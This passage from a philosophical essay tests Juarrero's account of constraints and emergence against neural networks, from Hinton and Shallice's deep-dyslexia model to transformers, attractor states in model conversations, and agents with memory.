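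Unclocked hardware can also have abilities that its designers did not plan. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to configure 100 cells of a logic chip, with no clock, to distinguish a low tone from a high one. The best circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled some cells that had no wired connection to its output, so those cells must have influenced the others in some indirect physical way. The circuit also performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

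The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed building machines like this on purpose. He calls the idea "mortal computation" because what such a machine learns works only on its own hardware and is lost when that hardware fails. In return, the machine might use much less energy than a digital computer.

Such a machine would have no separate software to copy, and Seth says the same about brains. But this cannot be enough for a mind, because Thompson's circuit depended on the physical details of its chip and could only tell two tones apart.

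## Neural networks in Juarrero's own argument

A computer program helped persuade Juarrero of her theory. On Brain Inspired, she recalled that she had been thinking about intentions for ages but did not start writing *Dynamics in Action* until she read about an artificial neural network. When researchers damaged the network, it made the same kinds of mistakes as people with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage.

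Juarrero appeals to artificial networks twice in her 2000 article. She says they suggest that the organization of a system's dynamics "can embody a robust sense of semantics," so a pattern of activity could carry meaning because of how it is organized. She also says that "leakage" between levels, which helps organisms withstand noise, lets artificial networks generalize, or respond correctly to new cases.

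The claim about leakage is doubtful. Murphy's 1999 example, a network that distinguished mines from rocks, had no connections from later units back to earlier ones. It could still correctly classify most sonar echoes outside its training data. Feedback may help a network generalize, but it isn't necessary.

Juarrero returns to neural networks in chapter 7 of her 2023 book. According to a reader's notes, *#JuarreroBook Ch. 7 "Catalysts, Loops, and Closure" Part I*, she uses backpropagation, the usual method of training a network, as an example of a loop that can "import spatial and temporal information about the world" into a process. The chapter also cites the dyslexia networks.

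### A network that misreads words

Someone with deep dyslexia may read the word RIVER as "ocean." This is a semantic error, because the two words are related in meaning. Most patients also make visual errors, such as reading SCANDAL as "sandals," and mixed errors, such as reading SHIRT as "skirt." One patient read SYMPATHY as "orchestra," presumably by way of "symphony."

This combination puzzled psychologists, Plaut and Shallice (1993) explain in *Deep Dyslexia*, because confusing how two words look and confusing what they mean seem to be separate faults. Most earlier theories therefore assumed damage in more than one place, which made it hard to explain why nearly every patient had both problems.

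In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice showed that damage in one place could be enough. They built a network of simple units, each with an activity between 0 and 1 that depended on the signals it received from other units. The units formed four groups:

- 28 letter units, each standing for a letter in a particular position, such as C at the start of a word
- 40 intermediate units, which passed activity from the letter units to the meaning units
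- 68 meaning units, each standing for a feature such as "brown," "mammal" or "found-on-farms"
- 60 clean-up units, which received signals from the meaning units and sent signals back to them

Some meaning units with closely related features also connected directly to one another. To keep the network small, Hinton and Shallice included only a random quarter of the possible connections between groups, which left about 3,300 in all.

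The researchers taught the network 40 words of three or four letters, eight in each of five categories: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. They chose the features for each word, about 15 on average. To train the network on CAT, they set its letter units to C, A and T and every other unit to 0.2, then let all the units update seven times. The training program compared the meaning units' activity in the last three updates with the correct features and adjusted the connections to reduce the difference. After about 1,000 passes through the list, every meaning unit was within 0.1 of its correct value for every word.

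Hinton and Shallice then damaged the network. They removed random units or connections, or added random noise to the connection strengths, and tested all 40 words on ten examples of each kind of damage. The network had no speech output, so they compared the pattern of meaning it produced with the correct pattern for each word. They counted an answer only if the similarity to one word was above 0.8 (1 is a perfect match) and at least 0.05 higher than for any other word. Otherwise, they recorded no answer. Two words with 15 features each would score exactly 0.8 if they shared 12.

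Reading CAT as "dog" would be a semantic error, "cot" a visual one, "rat" a mixed one and "mug" an unrelated one. With one exception, every kind of damage produced semantic, visual and mixed errors more often than random guessing would. Damage near the letter units produced more visual errors, and damage near the meaning units produced more semantic ones.

The exception was damage to the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units. When the researchers removed all of these, the network still got 40% of the words right and gave no answer for the rest. In 92% of the cases without an answer, its pattern of meaning was closer to the correct category than to any other, compared with 20% by chance. So when the network could not settle on a word, it usually still represented the correct category. Removing 30% of the connections from the letter units did more harm to this category information.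 The network got 35% of the words right, and only 48% of the patterns that gave no answer were closest to the correct category.

### Why the errors are other words

Training gave each word's meaning an attractor. The letters first produce a rough pattern of activity in the meaning units, and the loop through the clean-up units then moves that pattern to the nearest familiar meaning. A latch similarly moves a voltage from 0.3 to 0.96, but its state is one number, while a pattern of meaning consists of 68 numbers.

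The *basin* of an attractor is the set of starting points that lead to it. Words with similar meanings share many features, so their attractors lie close together. RIVER was not one of the 40 words, but the explanation would be the same. If damage slightly changes the rough pattern for "river," or shifts the edge of its basin, the pattern may start in the basin for "ocean." The loop then completes the meaning of "ocean," so the result is that word and not a mixture of the two.

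Visual errors can arise on the meaning side too. CAT and COT are spelled similarly, so they tend to produce similar rough patterns, although cats and cots have little in common. In an undamaged network, the basins are shaped to separate the two patterns. If damage to the clean-up loop distorts the basins, the normal starting pattern for CAT may lead to "cot." The letter units are working normally, even though the mistake looks like a failure to see the word properly.

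### What Plaut and Shallice changed

One network with many arbitrary features could have produced these results by accident. David Plaut, a cognitive scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Shallice therefore copied the original and built five others. They varied the number of units, the density of the connections and the position of the clean-up loop. In one network, the intermediate units did the cleaning up themselves. They also trained the five new networks on slightly noisy letters, so that each basin had to cover a range of starting patterns.

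The combination of errors appeared in all of them, apart from a few kinds of damage that caused hardly any errors. The figures below come from the network most like the original. They are the percentages of its errors that belonged to each type:

| | Visual | Mixed | Semantic | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage next to the letter units | 47 | 15 | 17 | 22 |
| Damage next to the meaning units | 30 | 17 | 37 | 17 |
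| Random guessing | 30 | 6 | 12 | 52 |

About a fifth of the damaged network's errors were unrelated to the word, compared with more than half expected from random guessing. The network gave a wrong word in only 7% of trials after damage next to the letter units and 4% after damage next to the meaning units. Patients generally make many more errors, perhaps partly because they have many more words to choose from.

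Hinton and Shallice's network had also made more mixed errors than would be expected if visual and semantic influences acted separately. Two of the new networks did not, and Plaut and Shallice concluded that this result depended on the network's design.

The best evidence that attractors matter comes from comparing two networks with nearly the same number of connections. One had 3,252 connections spread thinly among many units. The other had 3,134 among fewer units, with every unit in one group connected to every unit in the next, which made its attractors stronger. After the researchers removed 30% of the connections from the letter units, the network with stronger attractors completed more patterns, both correct and incorrect. It got 38% of the words right and gave a wrong word 32% of the time, compared with 22% and 12% for the thinly connected network.

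Plaut and Shallice also replaced the scoring rule with a second network that turned meanings into speech sounds, and the errors remained. This version could even make the "orchestra" kind of mistake after a single injury. The first network produced an incomplete visual error, and the second converted it into the sounds of a related word.

In a further experiment, they gave abstract words fewer features than concrete ones, so abstract words got less help from the clean-up loop and relied more on the direct route from the letters. Damage to that route made abstract words harder to read than concrete ones, as in most patients. Severe damage to the clean-up loop made concrete words harder to read, as in one rare patient.

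People without brain damage make similar mistakes. *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* (*Cognition*, 2000) reports both semantic and visual errors when people try to recognize the meaning of degraded words. It links this to a network that made both kinds of error when its input was degraded and when the network itself was damaged. This strengthens the case for attractors in ordinary reading, though similar errors cannot prove that brains and networks produce them in the same way.

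### How backpropagation works

Backpropagation calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts that connection's strength accordingly. For example, suppose three units form a chain in which the first connection has a strength of 0.5 and the second 0.4. The input is 1, and the correct output is also 1.

1. Run the network. The middle unit's activity is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the output is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.
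2. Compare the output with the correct answer. It is 0.8 too low.
3. Work backward. Strengthening the second connection a little would raise the output by 0.5 times as much, because the middle unit's activity is 0.5. Strengthening the first would raise it by 0.4 times as much, because its effect has to pass through the second.
4. Change each connection by the error times its influence times a learning rate, here 0.5. The second rises by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, to 0.6. The first rises by 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.16, to 0.66.

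The output is now 0.66 × 0.6, or about 0.40. Three more rounds raise it to 0.67, 0.91 and 0.99. Larger networks use the same method, with an extra factor because a unit's activity usually follows a curve instead of rising in proportion to its input. For a network with loops, like Hinton and Shallice's, the training program treats the seven updates as seven layers that share connections and works back through them.

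The network has two feedback loops, training and the clean-up loop. In training, the output affects the connections and the connections affect the next output. Like a thermostat, this loop reduces the difference between a result and a target that somebody else has set. It stops when training stops, whereas the clean-up loop runs every time the network reads a word. The backward calculation in step 3 is not a loop in the network's activity, since the units do not respond to it while the network is reading.

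Juarrero's argument depends mainly on the clean-up loop rather than on backpropagation. Backpropagation can also train feed-forward networks, in which activity passes through the units only once. Plaut and Shallice point out that these networks cannot develop attractors, because they cannot clean up a pattern over time. Attractors also don't require backpropagation. Plaut and Shallice trained another network, a deterministic Boltzmann machine, by a method that compares its activity with and without the correct answer supplied. After damage, this network made the same kinds of errors.

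They call backpropagation an implausible account of how people learn to read, but defend it partly as a programming technique for finding suitable connection strengths. According to Antikythera's *Ourselves*, researchers have since developed more biologically plausible versions, and there is some evidence of similar learning rules in the brain.

Juarrero's claim that such loops bring the world into a system also needs a qualification. Training can make a network's connections reflect regularities in its data, but the data may not represent the world accurately. The dyslexia network learned about cats only from a list of features that the researchers had written for the word CAT. If they had put "made-of-metal" on the list, the network would have learned that.

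### Did the attractor act on the network?

On the podcast, Juarrero recalled that one of the researchers, when asked about the network's errors, could explain them only by saying that it had "self-organized" a semantic attractor. She concluded that meaning was an emergent property that changed the probabilities of what the network did. She called this top-down causation and "strong emergence."

The word "self-organized" is partly justified. The researchers chose the meaning of each word, and therefore where the attractors should be, but they did not choose the shapes of the basins, which determine what mistakes the network makes. Chance also affected the network, as Juarrero would expect. After damage to the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units, the original network still got 75% of the food words right, but no more than 34% of the words in any other category. A second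 version, which started training with different random connection strengths, had no such advantage for food words.

Comparing the two networks with nearly equal numbers of connections tests whether organization makes a difference, as taking an ant out of its colony does. Although the networks had the same task and training, the way their units were connected changed how often damage led to a complete but wrong word. Their organization was therefore a cause in the difference-making sense.

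Strong emergence usually also requires the whole to have powers that its parts and their arrangement do not explain. In these networks, a fixed formula gives each unit's next activity from the current activity of the units connected to it. The formula has no separate term for an attractor or a meaning. The attractor summarizes where the formula leads from many starting points, so Bedau's weak emergence is enough to describe it.

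In the discussion that follows the chapter notes, Ulrike Hahn suggests that recursion might leave more room for higher-level causes. A network can store a summary of its earlier activity and use it as an input, so that it responds to patterns spread over time. A reader with the username dcm replies that the stored summary would then be the cause, and sees no strong emergence in it. This seems correct, because the summary is part of the network's state, and the network's rule still determines the next state from the present one. Memory lets the past affect the next state without adding any influence beyond the parts and their arrangement.

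### If the constraints were real

Plaut and Shallice contrast neural networks with conventional programs, which carry out stored commands one after another. But they ran all their networks on an ordinary digital computer, a Silicon Graphics workstation, using a conventional program. Either that computer had the constraints Juarrero describes, or it only calculated what a network with such constraints would do.

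If the constraints were real, then a clocked, discrete, error-corrected machine had attractors that changed what its parts did, and Juarrero cannot use the difference between algorithms and self-organizing systems to exclude computers. Her account would also have to give less importance to energy. The workstation needed electricity, but it would have needed it to run a spreadsheet too. The connection strengths explain why the network had these attractors, and any computer that ran the same program would have had them. The network also did not maintain its own parts. Neither constraint closure nor a special flow of energy would then be necessary for the kind of constraint that first persuaded her.

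Murphy and Brown would gain a useful example from this reading. In Murphy's case of the lamp in the window, the message made no difference to the current, but in the network, the activity of the unit for "has-legs" depends on which other features are active, so the same signal from the letters can have different results. The network is wholly physical and breaks no physical law. But the example also implies that a program with 40 words and 3,300 connections has the type of constraint they use to explain how thoughts affect brains. They could not claim that such constraints are special to persons, and would have to rely on the rest of their theory, such as the ability to evaluate one's own reasons.

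### If the network only modelled them

The other interpretation treats the network like a weather model. The network shows that attractors could cause the errors of deep dyslexia, but evidence from people is needed to show whether they do. Cognitive scientists lose nothing by accepting this. Guest says that simulating brain damage can provide insights into how such deficits might arise, and *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* concludes only that normal reading "may involve attractor dynamics."

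Juarrero would lose more. She could no longer cite the network as a case in which meaning changed what a system did, only as a reason to look for such cases in brains. She would also have to explain why connections between neurons can constrain them while numbers in a computer's memory, which affect one another in the same pattern, do not. Murphy and Brown could still say that brains may have constraints computers lack, but they needed a working example and would have only a hypothesis about the brain.

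The first reading fits the attractors better. Changing some of the numbers in the workstation's memory affected others, as with the count of foragers in the simulated ant colony.

It is much less convincing for the meanings. If somebody swapped the labels on two of the meaning units, so that the one for "mammal" now stood for "made-of-metal" and the other way around, the network would still settle into the same patterns and make the same errors after the same damage. What the units stand for therefore has no effect on what the network does. This is a problem for Juarrero, who says that behavior counts as action only if it flows from a mental structure "in virtue of its meaningful content."

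She could reply that meaning lies in the relations between concepts and not in the labels. The patterns for "cat" and "dog" would still be more alike than those for "cat" and "cup." The network does have such relations, and they may well be part of meaning, but they cannot be all of it. A different set of 40 things could be related in the same way, and nothing in the network would determine which set its patterns were about.

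Murphy and Brown already have an answer to that problem, since they tie meaning to a readiness to act. Hinton and Shallice's network could not do anything with a cat, so by Murphy and Brown's standard its attractors were real but had no meaning. To give them meaning, engineers would have to connect the network to sensors and limbs, so that seeing a cat could activate the "has-legs" unit and that unit's activity could affect how the machine behaved toward the cat.

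## Present-day language models and agents measured against the account

A present-day language model is far larger than the dyslexia network, with between a few hundred million and more than a trillion connection strengths, or *weights*. Each word it produces becomes part of its next input. This loop gives the model a kind of history and lets it settle into patterns of its own, so it is a harder case for anyone who wants to exclude computers.

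### How a transformer predicts the next word

Nearly all of today's language models are *transformers*. They work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, about four or five characters long on average in English. Given the text so far, a transformer outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next. Another program picks one token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the transformer again.

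Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, its *representation*, which at first is the same wherever the token appears. A process called *attention* then makes it depend on the tokens before it. The network computes a score *s*ᵢⱼ for how relevant each earlier token *j* is to token *i*, and also scores token *i* against itself. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ)

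It then adds information from those tokens to token *i*'s representation in these proportions. Suppose the text is "the river bank," and the scores for "bank" are 0 with "the," 2 with "river" and 1 with itself. The weights are 9%, 67% and 24%, so two-thirds of what attention adds to "bank" comes from "river." If the text had been "the savings bank," "bank" would have had a different representation, and different words would have been likely to follow. A large model repeats this in dozens of layers, with many sets of scores in each.

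Attention is a context-sensitive constraint in Juarrero's sense. It is more than a statistical link like the one in the card game, since changing an early word changes the probabilities of later words. But in these models, later tokens never alter the representations of earlier ones, whereas two water molecules that collide both change course.

### How much of English depends on context

Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, measured how predictable English is, and he already described its redundancy as the "amount of constraint" on a text. He calculated the effect of short contexts from tables of letter frequencies. For longer ones, he had a person guess the next letter of an unfamiliar passage until the guess was right. When the person knew the previous 100 letters, the first guess was correct 80 times out of 100. Shannon used such results to calculate upper and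 lower limits for the remaining uncertainty.

*Nacrith* (2026), which describes a compression program built around a language model, gives similar figures for one book, *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Compression tests prediction because a program that predicts a text better can store it in fewer bits.

| What the predictor can use | Shannon's English, bits per letter | *Alice*, bits per character |
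|---|---|---|
| How common each letter is | 4.03 | 4.57 |
| The previous letter as well | 3.32 | 3.42 |
| The previous two letters | 3.1 | 2.49 |
| A long stretch of earlier text | 0.6 to 1.3 | 0.92 |

Shannon used 26 letters and a space, so the maximum entropy is log₂ 27, or about 4.76 bits per character. Unequal letter frequencies reduce this by 0.73 bits, which is Gatlin's *D*₁, and the previous letter reduces it by another 0.71, which is her *D*₂. The total reduction for English is between 3.5 and 4.2 bits. About four-fifths of it is therefore context-sensitive, and most of that depends on letters before the previous one, which *D*₂ does not measure.

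Context removes 80% of the uncertainty that letter frequencies leave in *Alice*, and between 68% and 85% in Shannon's English. The comparison is rough because the *Alice* file includes capitals and punctuation. The language model may well have seen the book in training, too, since it is widely available online. For a more varied collection of texts, *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) cites 0.54 bits per byte, or roughly per character, for a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights.

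Shannon's experiment stopped at 100 letters. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, extended this to about 10,000 characters with four language models. At 100 characters the results fell within Shannon's limits, but for ordinary web text, uncertainty about the next character was still falling slowly at 10,000. In poetry it seemed to level off. By counting characters directly, without a model, they also found slight correlations between characters thousands of places apart.

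They think that words far apart in a text may depend on one another directly. They also discuss the possibility that every word depends on something the whole text has in common, such as its topic, which becomes clearer as one reads more. That would resemble Juarrero's second-order constraints, in which a whole affects its parts. But a topic may be nothing more than the words and what the writer meant by them.

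These figures describe a structure that English had long before language models existed. They show that a model's weights capture much of that structure, but they don't show whether the model organizes itself in any of the other ways Juarrero describes.

### What changes in training and what changes in use

During training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text and uses backpropagation to adjust the weights, so the past has a lasting effect on the model. When people use the model, the weights normally stay the same and only the text grows.

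By Montévil and Mossio's definition, a language model's weights are a constraint on the writing of a reply, because they affect the process and do not change during it. Each word of the reply is also a constraint, because it influences later words and stays fixed while they are written. The process therefore produces some of its own constraints, as a river does when it cuts its bed.

Whether a chatbot has a history depends on where one draws its boundary. If the system includes the text of the conversation, past events in the conversation affect what it does. If the system is only the network, the text is an outside condition, and the network responds to the same text with the same probabilities however that text was produced. The first boundary seems more reasonable for a chatbot, because the chatbot wrote much of the text itself. But even then, nothing carries over to a new conversation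 unless another program has saved information from the old one.

Juarrero also expects self-organizing systems to go through sudden transitions, but much of a language model's training is gradual. Scheibner and colleagues trained one of their models themselves, over about 30 hours. It quickly became almost as good as it would ever be at using short contexts, but its use of long ones improved slowly throughout training.

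Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measured a more abrupt change in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022). They saved copies of many transformers during training and checked how much better each copy predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This difference shows how much a model gains from the extra context. In models with at least two layers, the difference was small at first, rose sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed nearly level. Models with one layer showed no sharp rise.

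At the same time, certain attention units began to work together. One marks each token with the token before it. Another finds an earlier appearance of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. After one mention of "Ms. Okafor", for example, "Okafor" becomes more likely after the next "Ms." These units are called *induction heads*. When the researchers changed the design so that such units could form more easily, the jump came earlier in the larger models and also appeared in one-layer models. This is good evidence that the units caused the jump.

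The induction heads formed because they improved the model's predictions, not because anyone programmed them. Once they had formed, much of the model's behavior depended on context in a new way, and in that respect the change resembles the start of convection. The change took billions of tokens, so it was sudden only compared with the rest of training, and it depended throughout on a procedure that people had designed and kept running.

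### Models that read their own output

A standard transformer passes activity through its layers once for each token, so it has no clean-up loop like the dyslexia network's. Some newer models do have such a loop. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes *looped* language models, which send a token's representation through the same layers several times. It cites an analysis in which the representation eventually stopped changing for the vast majority of tokens, which means it had reached an attractor before the model wrote the next token.

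An ordinary transformer can still have attractors if it reads its own output. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied the idea in a form simple enough for exact mathematics. Instead of picking one token, Jones fed back an average of all of them, in proportion to their probabilities:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = Σₜ *p*ₜ(*x*ₙ) *e*ₜ

Here *x*ₙ is the current input, *e*ₜ is the list of numbers that represents token *t*, and *p*ₜ(*x*ₙ) is the probability the model assigns to that token after processing *x*ₙ. Each new average replaces the old one, and the prompt before it stays the same. The rule therefore defines a dynamical system, just as "halve the number and add one" does, but its state is a list of 896 numbers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the small model Jones studied most closely.

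Jones varied two settings: the *temperature*, which controls how strongly the probabilities favor the most likely tokens, and a setting that pushes the network's internal activity toward philosophical subjects. At some settings the model settled into a repeating loop of text, and at others it wandered chaotically. Jones proved that at one setting a cycle of eight steps attracts nearby states. At another, a cycle of two steps and a cycle of three both do so, so where the model ends up can depend on where it starts. Jones also used the network's equations to predict how long the model would stay near a cycle that had just disappeared. The prediction was right to within one round of the cycle in 42 of 48 cases.

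As with convection, a landscape of valleys and ridges can be more than a metaphor. The same experiments bear on the worry that digital hardware suppresses every small fluctuation. Computers round numbers, and grouping requests differently can change the last digits of the results. At chaotic settings of the smallest model, regrouping changed the text in 173 of 192 runs, but at repeating settings it did so in only 7 of 192. Error-correcting codes do not prevent this, because no bit has been corrupted. The model has amplified a tiny difference into a new course of events, as Juarrero says systems far from equilibrium do.

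Jones warns that ordinary generation is a different system because the text keeps growing. If the whole text counts as the state, the system can never return to an earlier state. Any attractor must then lie in something else, such as the topic, the style or the last few words. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) mentions a simple case in which a Llama model that was supposed to translate a text failed to stop and kept repeating itself in exact or nearly exact cycles.

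*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) looked for attractors in debates. The researchers had copies of the same model argue about 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, then represented each reply as a point in a 384-dimensional space. Different models' debates with themselves started close together and drifted toward different regions. The debates ended in similar places when the researchers repeated some of them with new random choices or gave both speakers neutral roles. When two different models debated, Claude Haiku tended to draw its partner toward its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

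One of their measures is weaker evidence of separate regions than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between a model's end points and those of its nearest neighbor by the spread of the model's own end points. Every model scores above 1, which they take as a sign of separate regions. But the average squared distance between two sets of points always includes the spread of both, so the score cannot fall below 1. Two models with the same center and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models score less. The repeated debates are better evidence, although 20 turns may be too few to show that the models had finished moving.

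### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

Anthropic described the best-known case in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on tests of the model. Researchers had two copies of the model talk to each other with little instruction beyond phrases such as "You have complete freedom." In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space in place of sentences. One conversation contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations analyzed, an average of about 96 times each.

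Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it emerged without intentional training. Ko and Geiping write that more than 90% of conversations moved toward this end state, but the system card gives that figure only for the talk of consciousness.

An attractor has to draw a system in from many starting points. The freest conversations all began in much the same way, so they are limited evidence of that. Automated safety tests provided better evidence because they gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. The model still entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of these tests. In one, it began by planning a criminal network and ended with lines about a gateless gate. However, when the two copies could end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before entering the bliss state.

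Ko and Geiping mention one possible explanation, that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. If every reply were 10% more effusive than the last, the tone would be about 17 times as effusive after 30 replies. A latch amplifies a small voltage in much the same way. The explanation is plausible, but it does not account for why the conversations became spiritual rather than, for example, humorous.

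Anthropic reported a larger comparison in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models. The bliss state appeared in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations but had disappeared in models from the 4.5 generation onward. Among these later models, 66% of conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 shrank to single emoji, and 55% of Mythos Preview's became circular discussions of how hard it was to end the conversation.

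The tendency to settle into some pattern has therefore lasted longer than any particular pattern. Training shapes which patterns a conversation is likely to settle into. The pattern is real in the sense that it affects which words come next, since a page full of emoji makes another emoji more likely. As with the dyslexia network, though, these results don't require any power beyond the weights, the text and chance.

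### What keeps the weights in being

A candle flame melts the wax it burns, but a language model does nothing comparable for its weights. The weights are stored in files that people copy and load onto processors, and running the model neither wears them out nor repairs them. Stored weights need no energy supply, though the processors need a constant one while they work.

The text does not form a closed loop of influence either. The weights and the early words help produce the later words, but the later words do not maintain the early words or the weights.

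A conversation in the bliss state comes closer to self-maintenance, since each ecstatic reply helps bring about the next. But it resembles convection rolls more than a flame. If someone stopped the conversation and started another with the same model and prompt, the pattern would probably form again, because the weights and the prompt are enough to produce it.

Companies also use models to train other models. When Meta trained Llama 3.2 1B, it used the predictions of two larger Llama models as targets, so the constraints in the larger models helped to produce those in the smaller one. This is more like reproduction than self-maintenance, and people decided to do it.

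Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that this difference is decisive. An organism's first goal is to go on existing, and "nobody told it to do so." An algorithm, he thinks, always acts on behalf of somebody else, even inside a robot. He is right that today's models do not make or maintain their own parts. He is less convincing when he adds that the patterns a language model finds are already in the data, and so are not emergent in the way a candle flame is, because the training text contained repeated names but no induction heads.

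### Memory, continual learning and robots

An *agent* is a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, for example by searching the web or editing files. Many agents save notes and read them in later sessions. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) considers whether a system has variables that "sustain each other across time," and finds that a model that starts afresh each session does not, at least between sessions. Saved notes partly fill that gap. Like the notebook of the man with memory loss, they let the past affect what the agent does even though the network has not changed.

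An agent can also change the program around its model. In "Darwin Gödel Machine" (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent repeatedly rewrite its own tools and instructions, and kept the versions that worked. Over 80 rounds, the best score on a test of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The model's weights stayed the same, and the researchers had chosen the test.

*Continual learning* changes the weights themselves after the original training. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried a version of this in "Self-Adapting Language Models" (2025). Their model read a passage and wrote its own study notes, and a program then retrained it on them. Without the passage in front of it, the model then answered 47% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Here the influence does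 run in a circle, since the weights helped produce the text that changed them. But this process did not preserve the weights very well, because learning new passages made the model worse at questions about earlier ones.

The idea of closure is ambiguous when applied to these systems. Suppose an agent keeps a file of instructions and a file of records, and uses each to correct the other. Each file is a constraint that helps maintain the other, so on a loose reading the pair is closed. Montévil and Mossio had in mind parts like enzymes, which break down unless the cell replaces them. A file may go out of date, but it does not decay in a few days if the agent stops working. If closure requires parts that would otherwise break down, the two files do not have it.

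"Robot Metabolism" (2025), by Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues, describes motorized bars with magnetic ends that can join into larger robots, which can then grow by picking up more bars from their surroundings. One robot used an extra bar as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill. Growing this way is closer to what an organism does than anything a chatbot does. But the robots could only collect bars that people had made, whereas a cell turns food into new enzymes.

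The verdicts for a chatbot, and the choices that could change them, are as follows:

| Condition | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Context-sensitive constraint | Met | Whether "context" means more than the surrounding text |
| Energy flow | Met while the model runs | Whether the system is the running computation or the stored weights |
| Correlation among parts | Met | Whether one-way influence is enough |
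| History | Met within a conversation | Whether the text is part of the system; saved notes extend it |
| Sudden transitions | Met in training | Whether a change counts if people run the process behind it |
| Attractors | Partly met | Whether returning to a topic or style is enough |
| Self-maintenance | Unmet | Whether a conversation that sustains its own style counts |
| Closure | Unmet | For agents with memory, whether the parts must be perishable |

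### Context and co-text

The meaning of "context" in the first row of the table is disputed. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding and Large Language Models* (Durt, 2025) distinguishes *co-text*, the text around a word, from context in the full sense, which also includes the situation, the speaker's purposes, shared practices and the world people live in. For example, "This is a very insightful paper" may be praise or sarcasm, and the surrounding text does not always show which.

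In Durt's view, language models compute relations among tokens, so they have only co-text. He does not dismiss them as parrots that repeat fragments of their training data. People produced that data while dealing with the world, and its patterns are closely connected with how people live. A model can therefore make up for much of the context it lacks, even though it does not understand what it writes.

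His distinction also helps explain why language models satisfy Juarrero's definition so easily, since the definition requires only co-text and not the wider kind of context. The fact that *u* almost always follows *q* is about co-text, and Gatlin's measures apply only to sequences of symbols. When Juarrero said on Brain Inspired that AI lacked a body and a social life, she was asking for more than her definition requires.

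Durt rejects the computer scientist Christopher Manning's view that meaning consists of connections among words and other things, and that language models learn some of it. Manning uses the example of the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one has some idea of what the word means, and hearing one played would add to it, but someone who has only heard that it is like an oboe also knows part of the meaning. Durt replies that the description helps only because the listener already understands words like "oboe," and that a person who knew only the relations among Chinese characters would not understand a Chinese book.

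Manning is right that understanding comes in degrees, and people learn much of what they know about distant places or past centuries from words. Durt's reply is still persuasive, because those words would be useless to someone who had no other contact with the world. The swapped labels in the dyslexia network raised the same problem.

Durt also rejects giving the model a body as a remedy. If engineers added sensors and motors, he says, the model would only receive "more co-text: data that relates to other data," and it would make no fundamental difference whether the data were real or artificial.

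This argument would also apply to the brain, which receives only nerve pulses from the eyes and ears and relates them to other nerve pulses. If that does not cut people off from the world, receiving only numbers need not cut a robot off either. Durt could reply that the whole person sees a cup, not the brain, but then the comparison should be with the whole robot, not the model inside it.

Durt also overlooks a difference between real and artificial data. If a robot reaches for a cup and knocks it over, the next image shows the cup on its side. A recording would show the same images whatever the robot did. A sufficiently good simulation would respond to the robot's movements, but only a robot in a real room can break a real cup. Murphy and Brown's theory of meaning relies on this kind of connection between a representation and what the system can do about the thing it represents.

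Sensors and motors would not give a robot everything on Durt's list. A child who learns the word "cat" already shares a world with the person who says it, and they can look at the cat together. A robot could take part in such exchanges only if people were willing to treat it as a partner and it could learn from how they responded. Juarrero wondered about something similar, a machine that people would raise like a child.
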